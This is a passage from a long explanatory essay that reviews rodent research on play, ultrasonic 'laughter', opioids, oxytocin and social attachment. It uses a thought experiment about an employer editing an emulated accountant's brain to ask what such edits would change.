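Young rats call to each other as they play, at a pitch too high for people to hear. *Dorsal column pathway is involved in tactile reward-induced affective 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations* distinguishes two main types of call. Calls at around 22 kilohertz last from about a third of a second to more than three seconds, and rats make them when they meet a predator, lose a fight or get a shock. Calls at around 50 kilohertz are chirps of at most 0.15 seconds, and rats make them when they play, mate or expect food. Rats also chirp when a person tickles them, and Panksepp described the chirping as laughter.

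*Refinement of tickling protocols to improve positive animal welfare in laboratory rats* compared young rats that received six daily half-minute sessions of playful handling with others that were given only a motionless hand in the cage. The playfully handled rats chirped more, whether the experimenter pinned them four times per session, once or never, so the hand's presence alone doesn't explain the difference. But chirping doesn't necessarily indicate playfulness, since rats also chirp when given stimulant drugs that make them play less.

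Opioids have a more consistent effect. Low doses of morphine make young rats play more, and naloxone, a drug that blocks the receptors morphine acts on, makes them play less. *The neurobiology of play*, a recent review, includes the brain's own opioids among the chemicals that increase playfulness. Pellis and colleagues suggest that opioids have a different role from dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and learning. Changing a rat's dopamine changes how hard it will work to reach a playmate, while opioids seem to contribute more to the reward of playing. If they are right, an editor could make the accountant less eager to start a game without reducing her enjoyment of the games she joined. Nobody yet knows exactly which circuits would have to change.

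### The periaqueductal gray

If rats can play without a cortex, a deeper part of the brain must organise their play. Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns*, looked for it in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region involved in many instinctive behaviours. They played with the rats by hand, sometimes tickling them and sometimes letting them chase the hand.

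The team first silenced the whole region in four rats by injecting muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. The rats chirped less when tickled and were less willing to chase the hand than after an injection of salt water. A vigorous tickle on the belly still produced some chirps, so the drug had not made them mute. The team also tried lidocaine, an anaesthetic, in six rats. It had similar effects on play but also disturbed their movements.

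The researchers then recorded 85 neurons in five rats during play and tickling. Of the 82 they could analyse while the rat chased the hand, 41 became more active, 10 became less active and 31 didn't change. The periaqueductal gray is made up of columns that run from front to back. The neurons that responded most strongly to both play and tickling were mostly in the lateral columns, along its sides, and none were in the two columns nearer the top.

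Chasing a hand and lying belly-up under it involve very different movements and sensations, so a neuron that responds strongly to both is more likely to be involved in playfulness than in running or touch. The team also tickled rats on a high, brightly lit platform, which makes them anxious and less willing to play. Fifteen of the strongly responding neurons, recorded in three rats, became less active there, from a median of 11.1 to 9.2 impulses per second. The drop was modest, but anxiety usually arouses rats, so arousal alone can't explain why these neurons respond to play.

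Finally, the researchers made neurons in the lateral columns sensitive to light, so that light from an optical fibre could switch them off. With the light on, the rats chirped less when tickled and spent less time playing with other rats. The light had no such effect on rats without the light-sensitive protein. The result for social play comes from only three treated rats, and the broader statistical test fell short of significance (p = 0.089), although the direct comparison during the light was significant (p = 0.016). The injections, the recordings and the light all implicate the same small region, and together they are more convincing than any one of them alone.

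### Newer work on the drive to play

More recent experiments have focused on why rats want to play. In November 2026, a team led by Ying Li and Ni Ji at the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing published measurements of dopamine in playing rats. Beijing Daily describes the work in *揭示儿童嬉笑打闹背后的多巴胺“奖励密码”* (北京日报, 2026). Software divided the rats' play into actions lasting less than a second, while an optical fibre measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Dopamine generally rose when a rat chased or pounced and fell when its partner held it down.

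The team repeated this in rats with a defective Shank3 gene, a model of autism. In these rats the response to play was weaker or even reversed, and dopamine rose more when a rat stood alone. The team then stimulated the dopamine neurons each time one of these rats began a chosen play action, such as a pounce. The rats performed that action more often, and the effect persisted ten days after the stimulation stopped.

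This is probably the closest anyone has come to the kind of edit an employer would want, although the researchers were trying to increase play. An editor might do the opposite and briefly lower the accountant's dopamine whenever she reached for the cards. Her brain would then learn to play less, so the editor would only have to recognise the start of a game, rather than find or delete a play circuit.

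Lee, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *The nucleus accumbens to ventral pallidum pathway regulates social play behavior*, studied the ventral pallidum, the next stage of the reward system. They injected this region in 24 young rats with either muscimol, which silences it, or a harmless fluid, and gave each rat ten minutes with a stranger. The rats given muscimol played much less but sniffed and groomed the other rat as much as usual. In a second experiment, stimulating the nerve fibres that normally inhibit the pallidum had the same effect. This is encouraging for an employer, because the rats lost much of their play without losing interest in company.

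The rats also spent more time exploring the cage, but the researchers counted walking, rearing and even sitting as exploration. Rats that had stopped wrestling had more of the ten minutes left for these activities, so the increase doesn't show that they became more curious or that the brain handles play and exploration separately. It does show that they could still move about.

Play is harder to separate from liking the playmate. Hayashi, Tateishi and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin facilitates human touch-induced play behavior in rats*, tickled young rats daily for ten days. The rats avoided the experimenter's hand on the first day, but by the end they sought it out and preferred the room where they were tickled. They also developed more receptors for oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, in the nucleus accumbens and part of the hypothalamus. When the team blocked the receptors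 in the hypothalamus, the rats chirped less, refused more tickles, spent less time near the hand and lost their preference for the room. The team didn't test whether the rats cared whose hand it was, so the experiment doesn't show attachment to an individual. Still, if oxytocin works similarly in people, editing the accountant's enjoyment of play could also weaken her fondness for the people she plays with.

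### Does the cortex have to join in?

All these experiments measure how rats behave. An employer may care only about behavior, but whether the accountant would miss play, or enjoy it, depends on where feelings come from.

Panksepp thought emotional feelings arise in the same deep brain circuits as emotional behaviour. In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences* (2011), he argues that electrically stimulating these circuits sets off emotional behaviour, that animals work to get or avoid the stimulation, and that people stimulated in comparable places report comparable feelings. Rats still find such stimulation rewarding after losing their cortex. An older view, going back to William James, is that a feeling occurs when the cortex registers what the body is doing. Panksepp objects that this adds a step for which nobody has produced causal evidence.

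*Reconciling cognitive and affective neuroscience perspectives* (Panksepp, Lane and colleagues, 2017) is a written debate about whether deep brain circuits are enough to produce feelings. Panksepp and Mark Solms argue that they are. They consider the periaqueductal gray the most concentrated source of feeling in the brain, partly because very weak electrical currents there produce strong emotional reactions. Richard Lane and Ryan Smith, who start from research on people, reply that the cortex also has to represent an emotional response before anyone feels it.

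Other critics disagree with Panksepp more deeply. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks that the circuits behind defensive behaviour can work without consciousness, and that we feel afraid only when the cortex represents us as being in danger. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett denies that each emotion has its own circuit. She thinks the brain constructs emotions by using learned concepts to interpret signals from the body.

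The available evidence doesn't decide between them. People can describe what brain stimulation feels like, but their cortex could be supplying the feeling. Rats without a cortex can't report whether they feel anything. Davis and Montag point to children born without a cerebral cortex, who smile and laugh at appropriate moments. The children seem to be enjoying themselves, but LeDoux could say that this is only behaviour. Davis and Montag also describe Patient B., a man who lost the insula, the amygdala and much else to an infection. Many researchers had thought these areas essential to emotional experience, yet he seemed to keep a full range of emotions. His case counts against theories that depend on those areas, but he still had some cortex.

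Suppose an editor deletes the accountant's deep play circuits and leaves her cortex unchanged. If Panksepp is right, the edit removes both her drive to play and the fun of it. On Lane and Smith's view, the result may be much the same, because her cortex would have no playful response left to represent.

On LeDoux's or Barrett's view, more might survive. Her cortex would still contain the idea of fun and many memories of playing cards with her sister, and it might construct some enjoyment or longing from them. The firm could end up with an accountant who never starts a game but occasionally wishes she were in one, which would be closer to depriving her of play than to removing her desire for it. To prevent this, the editor would also have to change the cortex, where her memories of cards may be mixed up with the memory and reasoning she uses for the accounts.

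### What else the edit would change

No known part of the brain produces only play. The ventral pallidum comes close in a ten-minute test, but Lee and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which injecting the same drug there made mother rats take less care of their young. The ventral pallidum also responds to the value of rewards in general, including food. An edit there might leave the accountant sociable but less interested in food or a bonus.

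Reducing dopamine raises a similar problem, because the accountant presumably needs it to care whether the books balance. Lowering it briefly when a card game starts might preserve that motivation, but lowering it generally probably would not.

Stimulants show that an employer might suppress play unintentionally. Cid-Jofré, Bahamondes and colleagues (2024) report in *Psychostimulants and social behaviors* that cocaine, amphetamine and methylphenidate (Ritalin) all reduce play in young rats. Doctors prescribe the last two for attention disorders. Both raise dopamine, but they suppress play through receptors that respond to noradrenaline, a chemical involved in alertness.

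Alexander's permanent, targeted dose of Adderall would therefore probably reduce play as well. Adderall is a form of amphetamine, and methylphenidate, another stimulant, reduces play in rats even when researchers inject it only into certain frontal areas involved in self-control. A single dose of methylphenidate suppresses play, but long-term treatment seems not to, perhaps because the brain adapts. An accountant who ran for years might adapt in the same way, but a copy that the firm restarted every morning from the same saved state would always be on its first dose.

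Opioids would be a riskier target. Reducing them should make games less rewarding, but the brain also uses them to relieve pain, and Panksepp believed they underlie social attachment. If an employer reduced them to stop the accountant from playing cards, she might also stop taking comfort in her sister's calls, or her headaches might get worse.

The periaqueductal gray has the most varied functions. Besides play, it helps control the voice and can trigger or hold back attack and escape. Davis and Montag describe cats that stopped hissing at a dog or attacking it after researchers damaged a small part of this region, and other animals that lost nearly all spontaneous activity after researchers destroyed all of it. An accountant needs some of these functions, because she has to speak to clients and start work without being told.

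An editor working on an emulation could be far more precise than a surgeon, silencing the strongly play-responsive neurons one at a time and leaving their neighbours running. But almost all of the ones Gloveli and colleagues found also fire just before and during a rat's calls, so silencing them might take away the accountant's laugh as well as her interest in games. Before deleting them, an editor would also need to know whether they fire during a real fight or an escape, which the team did not record.

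## What social attachment is and how the brain produces it

Deleting the accountant's interest in card games might also make her less fond of her sister, because the brain's own opioids seem to contribute to both play and attachment. To predict the result, an editor would need to know what attachment consists of and whether the brain can lose one part of it without losing the others.

The modern idea of attachment comes from the psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth, who studied the bonds between infants and their carers. *Opioidergic tuning of social attachment* (Galiza Soares, Sutley-Koury and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attachment system forms around a child's first carers and later takes in partners and friends. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* (Berendzen and Manoli, 2022) defines attachments as selective affiliations, which an animal forms with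 certain individuals rather than with company in general. The working definition used so far also includes comfort in that individual's presence and distress in their absence.

### A colleague, a firm and a copy

Attachment differs from sociability, which is the wish for company. If the accountant likes a full canteen and doesn't mind who is in it, she is sociable. Attachment also differs from cooperation, since two bookkeepers who dislike each other can reconcile a ledger together. Sexual desire often leads to attachment, but the brain can produce one without the other. *State-dependent μ-opioid modulation of social motivation* (Loseth, Ellingsen and Leknes, 2014) describes an experiment on prairie voles, small rodents that live in pairs. When researchers blocked opioid receptors in one part of the reward system, the voles mated as usual but did not come to prefer their mates.

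Loyalty to an organisation doesn't meet the definition of social attachment, because an organisation is not an individual whose company could calm someone. The accountant may stay late out of loyalty to her firm, but some of what looks like loyalty may be attachment to the people who work there, in which case it would weaken if they left.

Suppose she enjoys chatting to the man at the next desk. When he moves to another office, she is briefly sorry, doesn't look for him, and soon chats to his replacement. She liked him without being attached to him. An edit that removed only attachment could leave this friendliness intact, and an employer might want it in a worker who deals with clients.

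Copies are a harder case. Suppose the firm makes two copies of the accountant one morning. Both are attached to the accountant's sister. They know each other's childhood in detail, but shared memories alone don't make them attached to each other, and neither has any reason yet to miss the other. If they work side by side for a month, each may come to find the other calming and dread her deletion, and they would then be attached. Suppose the firm then deletes one of them and starts a fresh copy from the file it saved on the first morning. If the survivor takes just as much comfort in the newcomer, who remembers nothing of the month, she probably wanted the company of someone like herself rather than that particular copy.

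The same distinction matters in animal research because ordinary laboratory rodents don't form stable relationships and prefer new companions to familiar ones, according to *Reunion with a peer partner reduces PVN oxytocin neuron immunoreactivity*. Experiments on adult mice therefore mostly concern sociability. Even a preference for one individual doesn't necessarily show attachment. Beery, Lopez and Blandino found that meadow voles have preferred companions but little motivation to reach them, which suggests that they tolerate company more than they enjoy it.

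### PANIC/GRIEF and CARE

Two of Panksepp's seven emotional systems are particularly relevant to attachment. PANIC/GRIEF makes a young animal cry and search when it loses its mother, and CARE makes the mother look after it. Toronchuk and Ellis (2013), who build on Panksepp's list in *Affective Neuronal Selection*, say that PANIC/GRIEF creates bonds through the need for others and that CARE covers caring for others, especially offspring.

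Both systems can operate in one adult relationship. If the accountant's sister falls ill and stops calling, PANIC/GRIEF would make the accountant long to hear from her, and CARE would make the accountant want to find her sister a doctor. If an editor removed only PANIC/GRIEF, the accountant might still spend the afternoon worrying.

Researchers located PANIC/GRIEF mainly by electrically stimulating animals' brains. *Emotional pain in non-human mammals* (Mota-Rojas, Whittaker and colleagues, 2026) lists the places where this set off distress calls, including the periaqueductal gray (the midbrain region that also contains play-responsive neurons) and part of the thalamus. Stimulation triggered the calls even in animals without a neocortex.

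The cortex still affects how much an animal calls. Isolated infant macaques normally make more than 20 distress calls a minute, but those with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, made fewer than 10. This doesn't necessarily mean that they were less distressed. Mota-Rojas and colleagues also describe macaques with cingulate damage that moved about less and touched other monkeys only a third as often as intact ones. An edited accountant could likewise stop asking for her sister but still miss her, so her silence wouldn't show that the edit had removed her attachment.

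### The brain opioid theory

In 1978 Panksepp and his colleagues proposed that social attachment works like a mild addiction to the brain's own opioids. The theory has five steps:

1. Friendly contact, such as grooming or a mother's touch, makes the brain release opioids, which are calming and pleasant.
2. With repeated contact, the brain comes to depend on the opioids that a companion's presence releases.
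3. When the companion leaves, opioid levels fall and the animal goes into a kind of withdrawal.
4. The withdrawal is distressing, so the animal cries and searches.
5. Reunion releases opioids again and ends the distress, so the animal learns to stay close.

Panksepp's group noticed that people withdrawing from opiates weep and become anxious and depressed, much as people do when they lose someone. The group also suggested that the circuits for separation distress evolved from older circuits for pain, which opioids relieve.

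Some direct evidence supports the first step. Loseth and colleagues report that monkeys had much more beta-endorphin, a brain opioid, in their spinal fluid after grooming. The second step has less support. *Effects of Morphine and Naloxone on Separation Distress and Approach Attachment* (Herman and Panksepp, 1978) cites experiments in which cells in a dish became dependent on opioids after long exposure, but these don't show that a companion can have the same effect on a brain. The theory also doesn't explain why the accountant depends on her sister rather than on anyone who is kind to her. Loseth and colleagues suggest that opioids released in someone's company mark that individual as better than the alternatives.

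### Morphine in place of a mother

Herman and Panksepp tested the theory on guinea pigs, which are born with well-developed brains and cry loudly when left alone. They put 43 infants one at a time in a soundproofed box for 15 minutes and counted their calls. After an injection of salt water, the infants called more than 150 times a minute. Morphine reduced this sharply:

| Morphine (mg per kg of body weight) | Fall in distress calls | Effect on movement |
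|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35% | No reliable change |
| 0.5 | 61% | No reliable change |
| 0.75 | 75% | No reliable change |
| 5 | About 94% | Clear reduction |

Mota-Rojas and colleagues write that low doses of morphine cut the infants' calls to about 6 per cent of their usual number, but that figure comes from the highest dose. Infants given that dose still ran from the experimenter's hand, so they weren't helpless, but sedation may explain some of their silence. The results at lower doses are better evidence that morphine relieved the distress itself. But the infants given those doses had hardly moved even without the drug, so the experiment could easily have missed a sedative effect.

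Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, should have the opposite effect. In nine adult guinea pigs, it raised the rate from 50 calls a minute to 76. In infants the rise was too small to be reliable, perhaps because they were already calling about as fast as they could.

In a second experiment, Herman and Panksepp put the mother in a small wire cage in one corner of the box. Juveniles spent 71 per cent of a ten-minute test beside her, while others spent 23 per cent beside an empty cage. Morphine cut the time near the mother to between 44 and 66 per cent of its usual level, although the drop at the lowest dose could have been chance. The young animals apparently needed her less when a drug supplied what her company normally would. If so, naloxone should have made them stay closer, but it had no consistent effect.

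An employer could therefore try raising the accountant's opioid signals when she is alone. She might stop missing her sister, but she might also stop calling her. Brains adapt to opioids, so in a long-lived copy the editor would also have to prevent that adaptation. The edit might also make her worse at her job. Galiza Soares and colleagues report that people in maintenance treatment for opioid addiction were worse at recognising facial expressions and judging social situations, although addiction and the life that goes with it may explain some of this.

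### The same drug with opposite effects

Opiates also quieten other isolated young animals. Panksepp (1978), in *The biology of social attachments*, reports that low doses of morphine (0.1 to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram) greatly reduced crying in puppies without grossly disturbing their behaviour. Loseth and colleagues list similar results in rat pups, chicks and infant rhesus monkeys. Company normally reduces crying in rat pups, but blocking opioid receptors abolished this effect.

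Results in chicks were more mixed. Panksepp, Bean and Bishop, in *Opioid blockade and social comfort in chicks*, found that naloxone increased crying more in chicks tested in groups than in chicks tested alone. This fits the theory, because a chick with company should have more opioid activity to block. But drugs that blocked serotonin or acetylcholine, two other signalling chemicals, had a similar effect, so opioids are probably not the only chemicals that make company comforting.

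Results from older animals seem to contradict each other. After a short isolation, monkeys on morphine groom others less, and monkeys on opioid blockers ask for more grooming. In adult rats, morphine increases grooming and blockers reduce it, and both drugs affect play in young rats the same way. Loseth and colleagues think the animal's state explains the difference, rather than its species. A distressed animal seeks company for relief, so it needs company less when a drug relieves the distress. A comfortable animal seeks company for pleasure, and opioids increase that pleasure.

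If they are right, lowering the accountant's opioid signals to make card games less rewarding could change her in opposite ways on different days. On a good day she might skip the game, as the editor intended, but on a day when she is already missing her sister, she might become more distressed and call her more often.

Evidence from humans is more limited, because it would be unethical to isolate children and give them morphine. Galiza Soares and colleagues describe studies in which adults who took naltrexone, another opioid blocker, felt less connected to other people in daily life and when reading affectionate messages from those close to them. This suggests that opioids also contribute to the comfort people get from contact.

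### Mice without the receptor

Drugs wear off, and an employer would probably prefer a permanent change. The nearest animal equivalent is a mouse that lacks the gene for the mu-opioid receptor, the one through which morphine mainly acts. Loseth and colleagues describe an experiment by Anna Moles and others in which pups of this kind showed less interest in cues associated with their mothers and less distress when separated from them. The pups responded normally to other threats, so the deletion had not simply made them fearless or unable to call.

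This might encourage an employer who wanted a worker with no attachments, but not someone who wanted to spare the accountant her grief and keep the comfort of her sister's calls, because the mice lost some of both. Natural variation in the receptor gene also seems to affect both. Loseth and colleagues report that people and monkeys with certain variants react more strongly to separation and get more out of affectionate contact, though Galiza Soares and colleagues warn that findings on these variants are inconsistent across studies.

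Deleting the receptor also makes mice repeat movements pointlessly, build abnormal nests and seem more anxious, and some researchers use these mice as a model of autism. The mice get less reward from alcohol and cocaine too. An accountant with the same deletion might lose other pleasures along with her attachment to her sister.

### Voles without oxytocin receptors

People associate love more with oxytocin than with opioids. Much of oxytocin's reputation comes from studies of prairie voles, which are among the 4 to 9 per cent of mammal species that are socially monogamous. A mated pair shares a nest, raises pups together and drives off strangers. To test for a bond, researchers let a vole choose between its partner and a stranger and time how long it huddles with each.

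Decades of drug studies suggested that this preference depended on oxytocin. Voles given extra oxytocin bonded faster, and voles given drugs that blocked its receptors failed to bond. Then Devanand Manoli's group at the University of California, San Francisco, used gene editing to breed voles without working oxytocin receptors. These voles still preferred their partners after a week together, and they also looked after their pups.

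Berendzen and Manoli offer several explanations for the difference. The drugs may have affected other receptors. Oxytocin may control only some parts of bonding, or other circuits may do the same job. A brain that develops without the receptor may also produce the bond in another way. They cite zebrafish in which lowering the activity of a gene caused severe blood vessel defects. Fish that lacked the gene from the start had no obvious defects, because other genes became more active and made up for its absence.

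The accountant's brain developed with oxytocin receptors. If an editor deleted them now, her brain would not have had the chance to develop an alternative during childhood, so the effect might be more like that of a drug than of the gene deletion in voles. But most of the drug studies blocked the formation of a new bond, and her bond with her sister already exists. Nobody has deleted the receptor throughout an adult vole's brain to see what happens to a long-established bond.

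*Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* (Johnson, Zweig and colleagues, 2024) reports that a drug that activates oxytocin receptors affected male voles differently depending on when they received it. Males given the drug before four hours with a female bonded more readily, but those given it afterwards no longer showed a clear preference for her. The preference remained in a few males that received a receptor blocker with the drug or instead of it, though there were too few for a proper test. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the activated receptors signalled that a partner was already present, so the male had less reason to go to her. Morphine may have kept young guinea pigs from their mothers for a similar reason.

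*Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026) found a difference between the sexes in the edited voles. After only six hours with a male, females without the receptor preferred him as strongly as normal females preferred their partners, and they avoided strangers more than normal females did. Among males tested after five days, all ten normal voles preferred their partners. Of the nine without the receptor, five preferred the partner, three preferred the stranger and one had no strong preference. The bond could form without the receptor, but it was less reliable in males. The groups were too small for the exact proportions to mean much.

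### Friends and mates

Vole friendships may be a better comparison for the accountant and her sister than bonds between vole mates. *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships*, from Annaliese Beery's laboratory at Berkeley, examined same-sex companions among the edited voles. Normal voles become friends in about 24 hours, while those without the receptor took up to a week, according to Neuroscience News' *Friendship Chemistry*. When the researchers introduced unfamiliar voles, the edited voles soon lost interest in their original friends. They also pressed a lever about as often to reach a stranger as to reach a friend, according to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*. They did work harder to reach a mate, Popular Science's *Love hormone could be key to friendship* reports.

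The edited voles still sought company, but they cared less about whose it was. An employer could find this useful, since an accountant who would happily talk to anyone is easier to keep content than one who needs a particular person. But the study also shows that an edit can affect some bonds very differently from others. A similar edit might leave the accountant's marriage largely intact but weaken most of her friendships.

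A bond can therefore form without the oxytocin receptor, at least in an animal that never had it. Some oxytocin may still act in these voles through the receptors for vasopressin, a closely related hormone. An editor who deleted one receptor could easily be wrong to assume that this had removed attachment.

An editor might also move a bond instead of deleting it. The Transmitter describes unpublished work from Thomas McHugh's laboratory in Japan on adult voles with ordinary oxytocin receptors. When the team stimulated a pathway from the hippocampus, which is important for memory, to the reward system, a vole came to prefer its current cagemate to an established friend. If something similar worked in people, a firm could try to transfer some of the accountant's affection for her sister to her supervisor. But friendships seem more flexible than family bonds, so this might be much harder with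 a sister.

### Cells for needing company and cells for having had enough

The most detailed map of the need for company is in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days, keeping each one alone, and measured how much they interacted when reunited. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more contact it sought, up to a limit at about five days. One hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days. Liu and colleagues compare this to hunger, which grows without food and goes away after a meal.

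The researchers tested six strains of mice. Isolation had little effect on later contact in two of them, BALB/c and DBA, but a large effect in another, FVB. The researchers then recorded neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus. Some, the "isolation" neurons, were active while a mouse was alone and fell silent as soon as a companion arrived. A separate group did the reverse. After three days alone, FVB mice and the less sensitive C57 mice had similar numbers of isolation neurons, but those neurons were more active in FVB mice. A person who copes well alone may likewise have the usual circuit with less activity in it. If so, an editor could reduce the circuit's activity without deleting it.

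The team used light to switch these neurons on and off. Activating the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more contact, but the mice avoided the place where this happened, so the activity was probably unpleasant. Silencing the neurons made isolated mice seek less contact when they met a companion. Activating the "reunion" neurons also made isolated mice seek less contact, but the mice liked the place where this happened. Most reunion neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to isolation neurons, so being with other mice can turn off the need for contact.

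The isolation neurons send signals to several parts of the brain. When the researchers stimulated only the branch to the lateral habenula, a region involved in unpleasant experiences, the mice avoided the place where it happened but did not seek more company or eat less. When they stimulated the branch to a region that controls appetite, the mice ate less but showed no sign of discomfort. This is especially relevant to editing because, at least in mice, the unpleasantness of being alone travels partly along a separate pathway.

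Another experiment shows why these neurons can't explain attachment on their own. Mice separated by a perforated divider could hear and smell each other but not touch, and they still needed contact afterwards as much as mice kept completely alone. When isolated FVB mice ran 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, they sought less contact afterwards, and the cloth reduced activity in more than 90 per cent of their isolation neurons. If cloth can partly satisfy the need, it isn't a need for a particular sister. The accountant's sister comforts her by phone, without touch, so the accountant's attachment must involve memory and recognition that the mouse experiments did not test.

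In *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*, Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) marked neurons in the same part of the hypothalamus that became active when isolated female mice met another female. Temporarily silencing these neurons made the females investigate, call to and mount the visitor less. But killing the neurons reduced only the mounting, possibly because other neurons took over between the surgery and the test. As with stimulants, a copy might adapt to an edit if it ran for long enough.

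Zhao's marked neurons and Liu's reunion neurons both respond to company, but activating Zhao's made mice with companions seek more contact, while activating Liu's made isolated mice seek less. They are probably different cells that lie close together. An editor who chose neurons only because they fired when the accountant spoke to her sister might therefore increase the accountant's need for the calls.

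### Keeping the comfort without the distress

An employer might want to remove the accountant's distress at her sister's absence but keep her pleasure in her sister's calls. This would answer some of the complaints about a harsher edit, and she would probably work better than someone who was pining. The habenula result is the best evidence that such an edit might be possible. But Liu and colleagues only stimulated that branch. They showed that its activity can make a mouse uncomfortable, but did not test whether a lonely mouse would feel fine without it.

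The opioid evidence is less favourable to editing out distress alone. Distress at separation and interest in the mother both fell in guinea pigs given morphine and in mice without the mu-opioid receptor. Morphine and the loss of the receptor both affect a signal that contributes to comfort and distress, so an editor would have to intervene later in the pathway, where the two may separate.

Some of the comfort may also be relief. If the accountant has been worrying because she hasn't heard from her sister for a week, part of her pleasure when the phone rings is that the worry ends. An edit that prevented the worry would also remove that part of the pleasure. Liu's findings on reunion neurons don't show how large that part is. Mice like having these neurons activated, but the neurons also inhibit the isolation neurons, so the appeal could be company, relief or both.

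The bond would have to depend on whatever pleasure was left, along with memory, habit and CARE. That might be enough while the sisters were in touch. Long and colleagues found that most male voles that preferred their partners had reward systems that responded more to the partner than to a stranger, even when the voles lacked oxytocin receptors. An accountant whose brain still responded this way to her sister would have a reason to choose her over other company.

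But pleasure doesn't build up during an absence the way the need for company does in Liu's mice. After a month without a call, the edited accountant would have no more reason to phone than she had on the first day, and she would always have invoices to check instead. The bond might last only as long as her sister kept calling. She would still prefer her sister to anyone else, but her sister's absence wouldn't distress her, so the bond would no longer be an attachment under the working definition.

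## Whether a trained adult still needs play

An employer could argue that a trained adult no longer needs play, which is a better reason to edit it out than the time it takes. Young mammals play much more than adults, and many researchers think that play helps their brains develop. If childhood games made the accountant more flexible or better with people, every copy already has those benefits. Her drive to play would then have served its purpose decades ago, and an editor could delete it without making her worse at accounting.

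This argument depends on the findings of some experiments that keep young animals from playing, because such experiments are the main evidence that play aids development. The argument fails only if the accountant would gradually lose the benefits of playing when young once she stopped, or if play also does something useful for adults.

### Rats that grew up without play

Psychologists often measure flexibility with a reversal test. A rat learns that one of two choices brings food, and then the researchers switch the food to the other. The sooner the rat stops going back to the old choice, the more flexible it is.

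*From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* (St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that play develops this kind of flexibility. In a 1991 experiment, rats that grew up alone were more rigid than other rats when the rewards changed. In a 2022 experiment, Ate Bijlsma and others kept young rats from playing and later gave them a reversal test. These rats used a simpler strategy than rats that had played, tending to repeat a choice instead of adjusting to whether it had just been rewarded. They also had weaker inhibitory signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps an animal stop doing what it usually does.

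Some of the deprived rats had an hour of play each day, which restored part of their flexibility but left their inhibitory signals weak, so weak inhibition can't fully explain the rigidity. An hour a day may be too little for normal brain development, or being alone may weaken the signals even in rats that play. Bijlsma, Vanderschuren and Wierenga (2023) report in *Social play behavior shapes the development of prefrontal inhibition* that the effect of play on inhibition also differs between parts of the prefrontal cortex and changes over time.

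Isolation in youth can have effects that an ordinary test would miss. Baarendse, Counotte and colleagues (2013), in *Early Social Experience Is Critical for the Development of Cognitive Control*, kept 12 male rats alone from about three to six weeks of age, when rats play most, and then gave each a companion. Another 12 had company throughout. From 12 weeks of age, the rats learned to watch five holes and poke their noses into whichever lit up.

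The isolated rats took about 33 sessions to learn this and the others about 36, which could easily be chance, and both groups then did it equally well. They differed only when the researchers changed the task without warning. If the light came on after seven seconds instead of five, or stayed on for half a second instead of a full second, the isolated rats were more likely to poke a hole too early. When they did wait for the light, they chose the right hole as often as the others. Speeding up the task affected both groups equally. By then the isolated rats had lived with a companion for about 12 weeks, so later company had not undone the effect.

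### Company without play

A rat caged alone has nobody to play with, groom or sleep against, and isolation is stressful in itself. The experiment by Baarendse and colleagues therefore can't show how much of the impulsiveness came from the lack of play. Daily play sessions help to separate the effect of play from the other effects of isolation, because a rat that spends 23 hours a day alone and still turns out more flexible must have gained something from the remaining hour. But rats also sniff and groom each other during that hour. *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats* describes another method, raising young rats with adults, which provide company but don't play with them.

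A third method is the barrier cage. Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues (2023), in *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*, divided cages with a transparent wall that had 98 small holes. The rats on either side could see, hear, smell and touch each other but couldn't wrestle. The team compared them with rats that lived alone or in ordinary pairs. The experiments used 196 rats of both sexes in all. The deprivation lasted either two weeks or about three and a half weeks. All the rats then lived in ordinary groups, and most of the tests took place weeks or months later.

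The lasting effects were almost all in males, and females showed none of the lasting changes in sexual and social behaviour. Males from barrier cages mated less vigorously. After the longer deprivation, about 40 per cent of them failed to ejaculate in either of two tests, compared with 12.5 per cent of males from ordinary pairs. Males that had lived alone did about as badly, which suggests the problem was the lack of play rather than the lack of all company. Deprived males were also more aggressive towards intruders, although for barrier males the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

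Male rats that spent two weeks behind a barrier were unusually keen on the company of strangers as adults, but males that spent longer behind one were not, which is hard to explain. Marquardt and colleagues suggest that play deprivation has opposite effects at two ages, and that these cancel out if the deprivation covers both. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The barriers also stopped the rats from grooming each other and halved their living space, so play wasn't the only thing the rats lost.

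For an accountant's employer, the tests that showed no effect are more relevant than the mating tests. Deprived rats of both sexes remembered objects and recognised other rats as well as normal rats did, and they were no more anxious. But the team didn't give them a reversal test, which measures flexibility. *Opportunities for risk‐taking during play alters cognitive performance and prefrontal inhibitory signalling* (Bijlsma, Birza and colleagues, 2024) did measure flexibility, and found that play deprivation affected it in both sexes. Deprivation also weakened prefrontal inhibition in both sexes and made females less anxious. Females may therefore be resilient in their sexual and social behaviour but not in their flexibility.

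Marquardt's team also tested whether rats would free a trapped cagemate while cold water dripped on it. For the first six days, rats from barrier cages took longer to open the door than rats from ordinary pairs. Over the next six days they were about as fast, though they still lived behind barriers. Each group had only four or five rats, but the result suggests that practice at a task can sometimes make up for missing play.

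### Smaller effects and no effect

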